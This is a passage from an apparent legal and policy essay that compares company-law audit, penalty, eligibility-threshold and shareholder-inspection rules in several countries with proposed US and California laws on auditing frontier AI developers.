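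Criminal penalties could also slow an audit, because executives who can be imprisoned for a wrong answer will want lawyers to review every answer. An auditor who used to get a reply in conversation may wait three weeks for a letter. When the SEC proposed its rule on misleading auditors, commenters warned that a negligence standard would discourage communication between auditors and the customers, suppliers and lawyers they rely on. The agency replied that it had for many years acted against people who negligently gave auditors misleading confirmations, and that it did not intend to punish honest and reasonable mistakes or vigorous debate about accounting. This is only partly reassuring, because new leadership could change the agency's intentions and the rule would still cover people who "should have known".

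Delay is the easier part of the problem to fix. Section 501 requires answers "without delay", and an AI law could set a deadline in days. Review by lawyers also has some benefit, because it makes answers more likely to be right.

The objection that personal penalties would make staff less candid is harder to dismiss. The OpenAI researchers who spoke to the Hugging Face investigators were forthcoming, but a researcher who feared prosecution might say only what she could prove. An AI law could reduce this risk by copying section 499's protection against self-incrimination. It could also limit the false-statement offence to statements made knowingly or recklessly, so that researchers could offer guesses, labelled as such, without committing an offence.

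A duty to answer might make some employees more candid. A researcher who talks freely to an evaluator may worry about her job, as some OpenAI staff reportedly have since the dismissals in October. If the law required her to answer, she could tell her manager that she had no choice. For this to work, she would also need protection from dismissal, which a criminal penalty for silence does not provide.

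### Who pays the executive's fine

A personal fine has little deterrent effect if the company reimburses it. UK law bars a company from indemnifying a director against a criminal fine, a regulator's penalty, or the cost of defending criminal proceedings that end in conviction. The company may buy insurance for its directors, but English courts will generally not enforce cover for punishment of a deliberate crime. The limits on indemnities apply only to directors, and many senior people at an AI developer are not directors.

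Delaware law, which governs the internal affairs of most large American companies, is more permissive. It allows a company to reimburse an officer's fines if she acted in good faith and had no reasonable cause to believe her conduct was unlawful. An executive who knowingly lied would fail this test, but one who neglected to keep a register of models might well pass it, so shareholders could end up paying for a fine imposed under the reasonable-steps standard.

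Neither a company nor an insurer can take on an officer's prison sentence or ban on running companies. A ban is perhaps the most promising penalty for AI executives who are careless but not dishonest, because it would hurt a rich person more than most fines would and is less drastic than prison.

### Proposals for AI companies

An early version of SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models, would have made people personally liable for what AI developers told the authorities, by requiring developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Start-up founders and investors objected that this could send people to prison for honest mistakes, although perjury requires a statement that the person knows to be false. In August 2024 the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, removed the provision and left only civil penalties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the amended bill the next month.

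More recent proposals would mostly penalise the company. Darryl Slabe, a lawyer who researches liability for advanced AI, wrote the most developed one in response to the Hugging Face breach. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes an offence based on the British crime of failing to prevent fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove that the company had developed and deployed an AI system, including internally, and that the system caused harm above a set threshold. The company would be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

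Slabe puts the burden of proof on the company because it has the evidence. This could help auditors indirectly. A developer that had refused to give its auditor the records of failed tests would find it hard to persuade a jury that it had been diligent, while one that had opened its files could call the auditor as a witness. But a developer that misled its auditor could be prosecuted for this offence only if serious harm followed.

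Slabe uses *Park* as evidence that American law accepts the principle, but does not propose extending it to AI executives. He also cites his work as a policy adviser in Australia, where he led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences, under which officers face up to 25 years in prison if negligence causes a worker's death. For simpler breaches, such as releasing a model without a required audit, he thinks the law may not need to require proof of anyone's state of mind. He concedes that offences of this sort rarely produce convictions, but argues that their purpose is to change how companies behave. Evidence from accounting fraud suggests that they will do so only if executives believe prosecution is a real possibility.

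The FRONTIER Act bill would imprison people who wilfully defy an emergency order, but it has no offence of lying to an auditor or a verification organisation. An existing federal law might fill part of the gap. It makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison in most cases, to knowingly and wilfully make a false statement in a matter within the jurisdiction of the federal government. Courts have sometimes applied this law to lies told to private bodies that carry out federal programmes. Verification organisations would hold a federal licence and report to the Commerce Department, so an executive who lied to one could risk prosecution even though the bill does not mention this law. The argument is weaker for the compliance auditors under section 4(c), and weaker still in Illinois, where the audit is a matter of state law.

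## Thresholds for developers, auditors and those who demand an inspection

A law's access clauses and penalties apply only to the developers it covers. Eligibility thresholds are the conditions that decide who falls under a rule, so they matter as much as the access rights themselves. Company law uses them to decide which companies need an audit, who may carry it out, and which shareholders can force an investigation when they distrust the directors.

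### Which developers must have an audit

British company law requires companies to be audited but exempts small ones. For financial years beginning on or after 6 April 2025, a company is small if it meets two of three conditions: turnover of no more than £15 million, assets of no more than £7.5 million, and no more than 50 employees. Public companies, banks and insurers cannot use the exemption whatever their size, and a small subsidiary of a large group generally cannot either. Shareholders with at least 10% of the shares can require an exempt company to have an audit.

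AI laws require an audit only if a developer meets every threshold in the law. Under Illinois's SB 315, the developer must have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and its revenue must have exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. California's SB 53 uses the same figures. A leading AI chip of 2023 could sustain about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, one chip would need roughly 2.9 million days to reach 10^26 operations, and 30,000 chips would need a little over three months.

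The July text of the FRONTIER Act bill from the U.S. House of Representatives keeps the 10^26 test and adds two tiers, both measured over the previous 36 months:

- A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must hire a compliance auditor.
- A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO).

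### Three invented developers

Suppose three developers have each trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Alder sells a popular chatbot. Birch is a research company that uses its model internally and sells almost nothing. Cedar is a young company whose sales are growing quickly.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Revenue, last calendar year** | $8 billion | $10 million | $300 million |
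| **Revenue, last 36 months** | $14 billion | $25 million | $600 million |
| **AI spending, last 36 months** | $30 billion | $12 billion | $4 billion |
| **Audit under Illinois's SB 315** | Yes | No | No |
| **Compliance audit under the FRONTIER Act bill** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **IVO assessment under the FRONTIER Act bill** | Yes | No | No |

Birch escapes all three, although it has spent more than the bill's upper tier requires. If it started selling its model and earned $4 billion over three years, it would need a compliance auditor but still no IVO. A company like Birch is plausible. When Ilya Sutskever and two colleagues founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, they said it would do nothing else until it had built its first product, a safe superintelligence.

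If Birch were a British company, it would need a financial audit despite its tiny turnover. A company that has spent billions on AI almost certainly has more than £7.5 million of assets and more than 50 staff, so it would fail two of the three conditions for exemption. The AI thresholds join their tests with "and", so a developer that falls below any one of them is not covered.

Birch would still have to report critical safety incidents under both texts, and under the federal bill the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its model in an emergency. But the Secretary would have no auditor's report to act on, and would mostly depend on Birch to say that something was wrong.

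Congress could bring Birch into both tiers by dropping the revenue test and keeping the spending test. The revenue test spares start-ups a cost they can't afford, but a $5 million audit would add half a percent to the spending of a developer that has spent $1 billion. Revenue also gives some indication of how many people use a model, but it doesn't capture internal use, which the bill expressly requires IVOs to assess.

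### Parents, timing and a threshold that only rises

Both texts add the revenue of a developer's affiliates to its own, so that a rich group cannot avoid the threshold by putting its research into a separate company with no sales. The Illinois text counts anyone who controls the developer "directly or indirectly". The federal definition covers only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, it would count a parent that owned Birch through a holding company but not one that owned Birch outright. This is presumably a drafting error, and a court might read it more broadly, but the sponsors should correct it. Neither definition covers an investor that pays most of a developer's bills without controlling it.

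The Illinois test is also slow to cover fast-growing developers. If a developer's revenue rises from $100 million in 2027 to $5 billion in 2028, it becomes a large developer only on 1 January 2029 and then has 90 days to hire an auditor. The federal bill would apply its thresholds on the first day of every month. A developer that passed the lower thresholds in March 2028 would have to hire its auditor by the end of June, assuming the duty was already in force.

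An auditor may first struggle to find out whether the law covers a developer. A British company files accounts that show roughly how big it is, but only the developer and perhaps its cloud provider know how many operations a training run used. The federal bill would require large developers to register with the Commerce Department and would fine them $10,000 a day if they didn't. That is a hundredth of the maximum daily penalty for refusing an auditor, so a developer near the threshold risks little by not registering.

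The Commerce Department would review the thresholds at least every two years, but could only raise them. The bill requires it to consider advances in algorithms, which would mostly justify lower thresholds. If better methods made training four times as efficient, a developer could match an old 10^26 model with 2.5 × 10^25 operations, and the department could not lower the threshold to cover that developer. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, is more flexible. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, has no revenue test, and lets the Commission change the figure or designate models below it on other grounds, such as number of users.

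*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. A low threshold makes more developers pay for audits they may not need, while a high one leaves the government uninformed about companies just below it. The second mistake seems worse when a single model could cause a catastrophe.

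### Who may audit a company's accounts

In the UK, only a statutory auditor may sign an audit report. To become one, an individual must belong to a recognised professional body and hold a recognised qualification, which takes exams and at least three years of practical training. An audit firm must be controlled by qualified people. Anyone who audits a company while ineligible commits an offence, and the government can make the company pay for a second audit.

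The auditor must also be independent of the company. The Companies Act bars the company's officers and employees, and their partners and employees, from auditing it, and an auditor who loses its independence must resign at once. The Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, adds detailed ethical rules, including one that generally bars a firm from auditing a listed company that would regularly provide more than 10% of the firm's fee income.

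Compliance auditors of AI developers face much looser conditions. SB 315 and section 4(c) of the federal bill require "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither requires a licence or an exam. The developer decides whether a candidate is competent, and nobody has to check its choice before the audit begins.

### The federal licence

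IVOs would need a licence from the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill creates. An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would keep them current, how it would prescribe corrective action, its subcontractors and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary could ask expert panels for advice on issuing and revoking licences.

The applicant would then have to satisfy two demanding conditions. First, it must have demonstrated its independence "from the artificial intelligence industry". This is broader than the British rule, which requires a financial auditor to be independent only of the company it audits. It is hard to see how an IVO could fully meet this condition when AI developers pay for its work. The regulations would have to define which ties compromise independence, and might allow fees but forbid shareholdings, consultancy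 work and free computing credits.

The second condition requires every element of the plan to be adequate to ensure that the models the IVO assesses achieve acceptable risk mitigation. No honest evaluator could promise this today, because tests can miss dangerous capabilities and an IVO can only recommend that a developer fix the problems it finds. A strict reading of the condition therefore favours applicants who overstate what their methods can do. The bill would then require the Under Secretary to revoke their licences if their plans proved materially misleading.

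The Under Secretary would also have to revoke a licence if new technology made the IVO's methods obsolete. British accountants face no rule this severe, though they must keep their training up to date. The rule makes sense in a field where a test can stop being useful within a year. But several IVOs could lose their licences at once, just after a new kind of model appears, when developers most need checking.

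### California's registry and its designated verifiers

California has taken a different approach with two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 will create a public registry of AI auditors. According to CalMatters Digital Democracy's *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit is one that examines the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether a developer followed its own safety framework would probably count, because SB 53 makes the framework binding, but a test of whether a model can write malware probably would not.

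To join the registry, an applicant provides its contact details, the laws it audits under, any certifications it holds, a description of its services and an operating procedure that refers to recognised standards. The list in Mondaq (2026) includes no exam or minimum qualification, so registration is not the same as a licence. The law is stricter about conduct. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, was materially responsible at the client for the subject of the audit. Their reports must also describe the audit's limitations, which SB 315 doesn't expressly require.

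An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The legislature weakened this rule, and the final version only forbids them to seek, negotiate or accept such a job while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to join a developer can therefore write a favorable report and apply for a job there as soon as their work on the audit ends.

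SB 813 adds a voluntary tier above the registry. The state's Government Operations Agency will designate as IVOs auditors who have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the agency to consider an applicant's technical staff, how it handles conflicts of interest, and whether it is free of the developer's control. The agency can suspend or end a designation under procedures it has not yet written.

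The law gives IVOs no right of access and states that no developer has to hire one. A developer's main incentive to do so is that an audit under the law's standards is relevant, though not conclusive, in a later lawsuit over harm the model caused. CalMatters Digital Democracy's *SB 813* (2026) records a far stronger incentive in the first version, under which courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. That presumption could have persuaded developers to give access to their files, but it would also have made them want the most lenient certifier.

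Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26, signed on 18 September, moves the agency's deadline for publishing its IVO criteria from 1 January 2028 to 1 May 2027. The order's deadline for the registry is less clear. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) says key work on it is due by 1 December 2027, while Mondaq gives that date in one place and 1 May in another. The ban on unregistered audits still starts in 2029.

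The order also asked experts whether the law should go further. Their report of 16 November, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends mandatory assessment by licensed IVOs, which would have sufficient access to models and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026). These recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature enacts them. Legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December, when they returned to Sacramento.

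| | UK statutory auditor | Compliance auditor, SB 315 and FRONTIER Act bill | IVO, FRONTIER Act bill | Registered auditor, AB 1405 | IVO, SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who approves the auditor** | Recognised professional body | Nobody; the developer judges competence | Commerce Department | State registers it | State designates it |
| **Competence** | Exams and three years' training | Experience with frontier safety experts | Approved plan and staff qualifications | Must list certifications and procedures | Demonstrated expertise |
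| **Independence** | From the company, with fee limits | No financial interest either way | From the AI industry | No interest that would impair objectivity | From the developer it assesses |
| **Must anyone hire one?** | Yes, unless exempt | Yes, above the thresholds | Yes, in the upper tier | No | No |

### How many auditors there are

No American government has yet licensed or registered AI auditors, so there is no official count. The UK, by comparison, has a few thousand registered audit firms. The federal bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, report every year on how many IVOs hold licences, how much work they can take on and how independent they are.

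The arrangements of late 2026 give a rough idea of the supply of assessors. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI have six people each. If the upper federal tier covered six developers and each needed ten assessors all year, IVOs would need sixty people, five times as many as those two teams combined, not counting staff for compliance audits. Demand is also likely to grow. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) says that dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits.

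Many of the people who could do this work can also work for developers. Of those who contributed to *Trust but Verify*, one has since moved to Anthropic, an adviser has moved to OpenAI, and another has gone to California's Office of Emergency Services. A strict cooling-off rule would reduce conflicts of interest but shrink an already small pool of candidates.

Auditors need funding as well as staff. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) discusses the passage of SB 813 alongside OpenAI's decision to cover the Hugging Face investigators' computing costs. If an IVO had to refuse such support to prove its independence, it would need to charge for its computing costs or find another funder.

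The federal bill lets an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment, as long as it remains responsible for the whole. This might be the quickest way to add capacity. A large accountancy firm could hold the licence, manage the records and interviews, and hire specialists to test the model. The subcontractors would have to meet the same rules on qualifications and conflicts of interest.

A shortage could also stop the scheme from starting. The duty to hire an IVO begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with the capacity to take on a client. The bill sets a deadline of 180 days for the licensing rules but none for the first licence. If no applicant met the conditions, the very large developers would never have to undergo an assessment.

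### When the developer chooses and pays

Under every American text discussed here, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to please the developer. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs". Because the pressure he described concerned future work, it can affect even an auditor that takes no fee.

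SB 315 and section 4(c) of the federal bill forbid making an auditor's pay depend on the result, and SB 813 requires California's agency to impose the same ban on its IVOs. Section 5 of the federal bill, which covers federal IVOs, doesn't repeat the ban and leaves conflicts of interest to regulations. It also doesn't limit when a developer may replace its IVO. Even where the ban applies, an auditor could still lose next year's contract over an unfavorable result.

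The British 10% limit would be difficult to copy. If an IVO earned all its income from six developers paying equal fees, each would provide about 17%. It would need at least ten clients to comply, and there may not be ten very large frontier developers. A general consultancy could meet the limit easily because it has thousands of other clients, but it may also sell services alongside the developer, as Accenture does with Anthropic. So lawmakers may have to choose between specialists that depend on a few clients and large firms that have other business ties to developers.

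Some of the best evidence on this conflict comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published an experiment on 473 of these plants in 2013. The researchers randomly picked about half of the plants, assigned their auditors, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool and had some of their readings measured again. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particulates, but 59% actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants reduced their pollution.

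The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from no longer letting plants choose their auditors. Repeat measurements probably accounted for some of it, and it is easier to remeasure a chimney's emissions than to recheck a judgement about an AI developer's precautions. Still, the result suggests that a ban on payment by result would not have been enough, because the Gujarat auditors lied to keep their clients.

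California's panel recommends that the state consider assigning auditors to developers itself, Jefferson Public Radio reports. This would remove the auditor's fear of losing the client, but officials could show favouritism, and choosing at random among three IVOs would be only a modest safeguard. The panel also proposes a surcharge on the fees developers pay to auditors, to fund a public computing service. At least part of that money would be better spent on the auditors' own computing, so that they need not accept it from the companies they assess.

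### Shareholders who can force an investigation

A company may do something alarming between annual audits, so several countries let shareholders demand a special investigation or inspect the books themselves. Most require a minimum shareholding, to keep someone with one share from burdening the company with demands, and many also require a reason that the law accepts.

Section 142 of the German Stock Corporation Act lets a shareholders' meeting appoint a special auditor to examine how the company's managers handled a particular matter. If the meeting refuses, shareholders can ask a court to appoint one. They must together hold 1% of the share capital or shares with a nominal value of €100,000, and must have held them for at least three months before the meeting. They must also show facts that justify a suspicion of dishonesty or a serious breach of the law or the company's articles. The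 company pays for a court-appointed auditor, who can inspect its books and require explanations from its directors. The auditor is normally an accountant, but the Act allows other expertise where the subject requires it, so a court could appoint someone who understands AI models.

The procedure can be slow. In 2016 Volkswagen's shareholders voted down a special audit of what its managers had known about cheating on diesel emissions tests. A court in Celle ordered one in November 2017, but Volkswagen took the case to the Federal Constitutional Court, and the dispute lasted for years. A frontier developer might replace its model several times during such a dispute.

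The Dutch inquiry procedure is more flexible. A specialist court in Amsterdam, the Enterprise Chamber, can appoint an investigator if there are well-founded reasons to doubt a company's policy or the way it is run. If the company's issued capital is above €22.5 million, applicants must hold 1% of that capital or, if the shares are listed, shares worth €20 million. In a smaller company, they must hold 10% or shares with a nominal value of €225,000. The investigator may see the company's records and question its current and former directors and employees. The court can take temporary measures, such as suspending a director, before the investigation ends.

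Japan and China let shareholders inspect the accounts directly. Japan's Companies Act gives this right to holders of 3% of the votes or the issued shares. They can also ask a court to appoint an inspector if they have sufficient grounds to suspect serious wrongdoing in how the company is run. Under the Chinese Company Law that took effect in July 2024, shareholders in a joint-stock company must together have held 3% of the shares for 180 consecutive days. Any shareholder in a limited liability company, the usual form for smaller businesses, may ask to see its account books and vouchers.

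A low percentage threshold can be very expensive to meet. For example, a listed developer worth €500 billion might have two billion shares, each with a nominal value of €1 and a market price of €250.

| Law | Minimum holding | Cost at the invented developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Germany, section 142** | 1%, or €100,000 in nominal value | €25 million |
| **Netherlands, inquiry procedure** | 1%, or €20 million in market value if listed | €20 million |
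| **Japan, account books or court inspector** | 3% | €15 billion |
| **China, joint-stock company** | 3%, held for 180 days | €15 billion |

Without the fixed sums in Germany and the Netherlands, applicants in either country would need €5 billion of shares. A pension fund or an association of small shareholders could probably put together €20 million, but hardly anyone except a large investment firm could put together €15 billion. If the developer were not listed, the Dutch alternative of €20 million would not apply, and outsiders might be unable to buy shares at any price.

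### Who could hold the right against an AI developer

A shareholding threshold limits the right to demand an inspection to people with enough money invested in the company. That suits an investigation into embezzlement, because the shareholders are the victims. But a person who might die in an epidemic that a model helped to start may have no shares, and a large shareholder may prefer not to know about a failed safety test that would delay a profitable launch. Shareholders lose money if their company causes a disaster, but limited liability caps the loss at what they invested.

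Company law already has ways for people other than shareholders to request an inquiry. In the Netherlands, an advocate general, a public prosecutor attached to the Amsterdam court, can request one in the public interest, and trade unions with members in the business have the same right. One union, Abvakabo FNV, used it against Meavita, a home-care group that went bankrupt in 2009, and the Enterprise Chamber found mismanagement in 2015. A shareholding test would have excluded the carers and patients, who were the people most affected.

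A surviving part of Britain's Companies Act 1985 also sets a threshold by headcount, letting either 200 shareholders or the holders of 10% of the shares ask the government to appoint inspectors. At the invented developer, 200 people could qualify by buying one share each, for €50,000 in total. The government can refuse such requests and seldom grants them. A similar rule for AI could let several thousand residents petition a court without owning any shares. But online campaigns collect signatures so easily that this threshold would filter out few petitions, so the court would need to examine the evidence strictly.

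For AI, the simplest choice is to let a public officer demand an inspection. The FRONTIER Act bill comes close, because it would let the Under Secretary order extra assessments. But the Under Secretary, who answers to a president, would hold that power alone. If state attorneys general also had it, one reluctant administration could not block every investigation, though a developer might face several politically ambitious officials at once.

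Employees are the most likely to know that something is wrong. A law could let a union, or perhaps ten members of staff, ask a court for an investigator, as Dutch unions can. Employees who asked for one would need protection against dismissal, and California's panel wants to extend the state's whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees. Staff might use the right in disputes over pay or office politics, but a judge who required evidence of a safety failure could reject those requests early.

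Victims of an incident have an even clearer claim. After the Hugging Face breach, the outside investigators had to agree on their questions with OpenAI. A law could let any organisation that suffered a serious intrusion by a model ask a court to appoint the investigator and set the scope of the investigation, with the developer paying. However, this right would arise only after somebody had been harmed.

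The Dutch list of who can request an inquiry looks like the best one to adapt, replacing shareholders with victims and keeping the public officer and employees. A court would decide whether the evidence justified an investigation, so the law would not need a minimum number of shares or signatures to screen out frivolous requests. The procedure would also need short deadlines, because an inquiry as slow as the Volkswagen case would report after the AI model had gone out of use.

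## How proper-purpose tests work

Under a proper-purpose test, a person may inspect a company's records only if the law accepts their reason, whereas a minimum shareholding requirement excludes people who own too little of the company, whatever their reason. Delaware applies a proper-purpose test to shareholders who want a company's internal papers, and the UK applies one to anybody who wants a company's list of shareholders. Although both use the phrase "proper purpose", a request that succeeds in one place can fail at the first step in the other.

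### Why an open right needs a filter

Until October 2007, anyone could get a list of a British company's members for a fee, without giving a reason. Mondaq's *Register of members* recounts how animal rights activists used such lists to harass and intimidate shareholders of companies they wanted to close. Bounty hunters and advertisers also collected names and addresses from the lists. An AI developer's internal records would attract worse abuse. A rival could buy one share and ask for the training methods, and a thief could ask how the company guards its weights.

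A company's financial auditor does not have to pass a proper-purpose test, because the appointment already establishes the purpose. The same is true of AI auditors under Illinois's SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act bill. A purpose test is useful when the law gives access to people the company did not appoint, such as shareholders, or outside researchers who may use what they see only for research.

### Five steps under Delaware's section 220

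OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, so their shareholders' right of inspection comes from section 220 of the state's General Corporation Law. Under the text as the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 21* (2025) amended it, a shareholder must satisfy these conditions:

1. She owns shares, in her own name or through a broker or voting trust. One share is enough, but a person who holds through a broker has to attach proof.
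2. She sends the company a written demand and swears that it is true, which exposes her to a charge of perjury if she lies.
3. Her demand describes her purpose and the records she wants "with reasonable particularity".
4. She acts in good faith, and her purpose is reasonably related to her interest as a shareholder.
5. The records are "specifically related" to that purpose.

If the company refuses, or fails to reply within five business days, she can sue in the Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court. She has to prove that her purpose is proper. If she wants only the list of shareholders, the company has to prove that her purpose is improper.

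A stated purpose fails the test if it is too vague. Northwest Industries, which was trying to take over the tyre maker B.F. Goodrich, asked for Goodrich's shareholder list, saying it wanted to communicate with other shareholders about their mutual interests. In 1969, the Delaware Supreme Court found that statement insufficient and ordered the lower court to dismiss the case, in an opinion that Midpage reproduces.

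Valuing one's shares is a much safer purpose. Avery Woods wanted to value a trust's holding in Sahara Enterprises, a private investment company that had underperformed the market, and to find out whether mismanagement was the reason. According to the Delaware court's opinion, Sahara gave her little beyond a list of stockholders, its bylaws and a summary of directors' fees. Reed Smith (2020) reports that the court called valuation the most straightforward purpose, especially for shares with no public market. A former employee with shares in a private AI developer could rely on the same purpose, but it would more readily get her financial statements than safety tests.

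A shareholder who is worried about the public has more difficulty showing the required link to their interest as a shareholder. Charles Pillsbury bought shares in Honeywell in 1969 because he objected to its making fragmentation bombs for the Vietnam War, and then asked for its shareholder list and its records on weapons. The Supreme Court of Minnesota denied his request in 1971 because he wanted to promote his political beliefs and had no real concern for his investment. Delaware's courts have been more generous. In 1987 the Court of Chancery allowed a conservative group to obtain Chevron's shareholder list so that it could warn shareholders about the financial risks of the company's business in Angola. A demand about AI safety would therefore probably do better if it emphasized fines and lost customers rather than deaths.

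### A credible basis for suspicion

The usual stated purpose is to investigate possible wrongdoing, according to Kennedys' *Books and records disputes in Delaware will look a little different now*. Shareholders who give this purpose must show some evidence of wrongdoing, and *Seinfeld v. Verizon* (2006) settled how much they need. Frank Seinfeld believed that Verizon had overpaid three executives, who had received about $205 million over three years. He admitted under oath that he had no facts to support the claim that the pay was wasteful.

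The Delaware Supreme Court ruled against the shareholder. It held that a shareholder must present some evidence of a "credible basis" from which a judge could infer possible mismanagement. She can rely on documents, testimony or logic, and need not prove that wrongdoing happened or even that it was likely. The court called this the lowest possible burden of proof, because lowering it further would mean requiring no evidence at all.

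In *AmerisourceBergen v. Lebanon County Employees' Retirement Fund* (2020), two pension funds wanted to investigate whether a drug distributor's directors had allowed it to break the law on opioids. The company argued that the funds had to say what they would do with the records and show wrongdoing serious enough to win a lawsuit. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments. A shareholder with a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing may investigate first and decide afterwards whether to sue, talk to the board or propose new directors. The court left room for an exception where litigation is the shareholder's only aim and a procedural bar, such as an expired time limit, would plainly defeat the suit.

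The funds had plenty of evidence because public authorities were already investigating and suing the company. California's lawsuit against OpenAI in November would probably help an OpenAI shareholder similarly. Press reports can also serve as evidence. In January 2025, in a dispute over the sale of Paramount Global, the Court of Chancery accepted detailed newspaper stories that relied on unnamed sources.

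The credible-basis standard is low, but it works badly against a company that hides things well. If a developer hid a failed test and nobody disclosed it, a shareholder would have no credible basis to suspect wrongdoing, whereas an auditor with a right to information could ask for all the tests. But without some evidence requirement, anyone with one share could search a developer's files in the hope of finding something, and the developer would spend a lot of money resisting people who had no case.

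### What the 2025 amendments changed

The old section 220 covered the shareholder list and the company's "other books and records", which it did not define. Courts had long read that phrase to include letters and memoranda among officers and directors, as Perkins Coie explains. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court also allowed a Palantir shareholder to see emails because the company had done important business by email. Solum and Shimada (2019), in *Del. Courts Continue Limiting Books And Records Demands*, wrote that the section had evolved into a way for shareholders and their lawyers to gather evidence before suing directors.

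SB 21, which became law on 25 March 2025, replaced the open phrase with a closed list:

- the certificate of incorporation and the bylaws;
- minutes of shareholders' meetings, and the company's communications to shareholders generally, for the past three years;
- minutes of the board and its committees, and records of their actions;
- materials given to the board or a committee in connection with those actions;
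- annual financial statements for the past three years;
- certain agreements between the company and its shareholders;
- questionnaires about the independence of directors and officers.

For AI safety, the important item on the list is the material given to the board. If the safety team sent the directors a report on a failed test before they approved a model's release, a shareholder could ask for that report. She could not normally get the raw logs unless the board had received them too. Even a written briefing might fall outside the list if the board took no action on it. A developer that wants to keep a test result from its shareholders therefore has a reason to keep it from its directors.

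That would be risky for the directors, though. In 2015 a listeria outbreak in Blue Bell ice cream killed three people, and a shareholder used section 220 to obtain the company's board records, which showed no regular discussion of food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that this supported a claim that the directors had made no serious effort to monitor the company's most important risk. Section 220 still covers minutes, so a shareholder of an AI developer could make a similar argument if the developer's board never discussed dangerous capabilities.

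SB 21 leaves two ways to get other records. If a company has no board minutes or annual accounts, the court can order it to produce their functional equivalent, which might include emails. Otherwise the shareholder must show a "compelling need" for specific records and prove by clear and convincing evidence that they are necessary and essential to her purpose. Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025) raised the possibility that this exception would make the limit on records ineffective, but the wording makes that seem unlikely. A shareholder can get board minutes with some evidence of possible wrongdoing, but to get the test logs she must prove, under one of the highest standards in civil law, that she needs documents she has never seen.

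SB 21 doesn't define "compelling need", so judges will decide how broadly the term applies. The new text doesn't apply to demands made on or before 17 February 2025, so courts have decided some cases since the reform under the old law. Lawyers should be careful about treating those judgments as guides to the new law.

The company can also require confidentiality and black out passages not specifically related to the shareholder's purpose. It can insist that if she sues, the court may read everything it gave her, which stops her from quoting one damaging line out of context.

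Directors have a much stronger inspection right than shareholders. They can examine corporate records beyond the closed list for any purpose reasonably related to their position, and the company has to prove that a director's purpose is improper. A single director seeking an AI developer's test logs could probably see more than all its small shareholders together.

### Comply or go to court in the UK

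The British test, in sections 116 to 119 of the *Companies Act 2006*, covers much less information. It applies only to the register of members, which lists the shareholders and their addresses, and not to minutes, emails or test results. But anyone may ask to see the register, including people who own no shares.

The request must state the person's name and address, the purpose, and whether she will pass the information to anyone else. If she will, she must name each recipient and say what they will use it for. The company then has five working days either to comply or to ask a court for permission not to. If it refuses without applying to the court, the company and every officer in default commit an offence, with a maximum fine of £1,000 each and a further £100 a day if the refusal continues. A court can also order an immediate inspection.

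Requesters face a heavier penalty of up to two years in prison if they knowingly or recklessly make a misleading request. The same penalty applies to anyone who obtains the register and passes it to a person they have reason to suspect of an improper purpose.

In court, the company must prove that the purpose is improper, and a judge who is in doubt should allow access. The Court of Appeal's *Houldsworth Village Management Company v Barton* (2020) shows how strongly this favours the requester. Keith Barton, a leaseholder in a building of 180 flats and a member of the company that managed it, wanted the register to call a meeting to replace the directors and the managing agent. The company pointed to his history of unpaid service charges and litigation, and a judge in an earlier case about a different building had found that he meant to harass the company or its members. The judge in the new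 case considered the new evidence, accepted Barton's promise to use the register only for his stated purpose, and ordered the company to hand it over. Lord Justice Floyd wrote that a shareholder who challenges the running of the company in good faith should normally have a proper purpose.

Judges are much stricter about the form of a request. A member of the Exeter Golf and Country Club wrote that he would show the information only to his solicitors unless he discovered wrongdoing, in which case he would publicise it widely. The High Court ruled in 2023 that his request was invalid because he had not given the required details of who would receive the information. Anyone planning to take an AI developer's records to the press would have the same problem, because they can seldom name every reader in advance.

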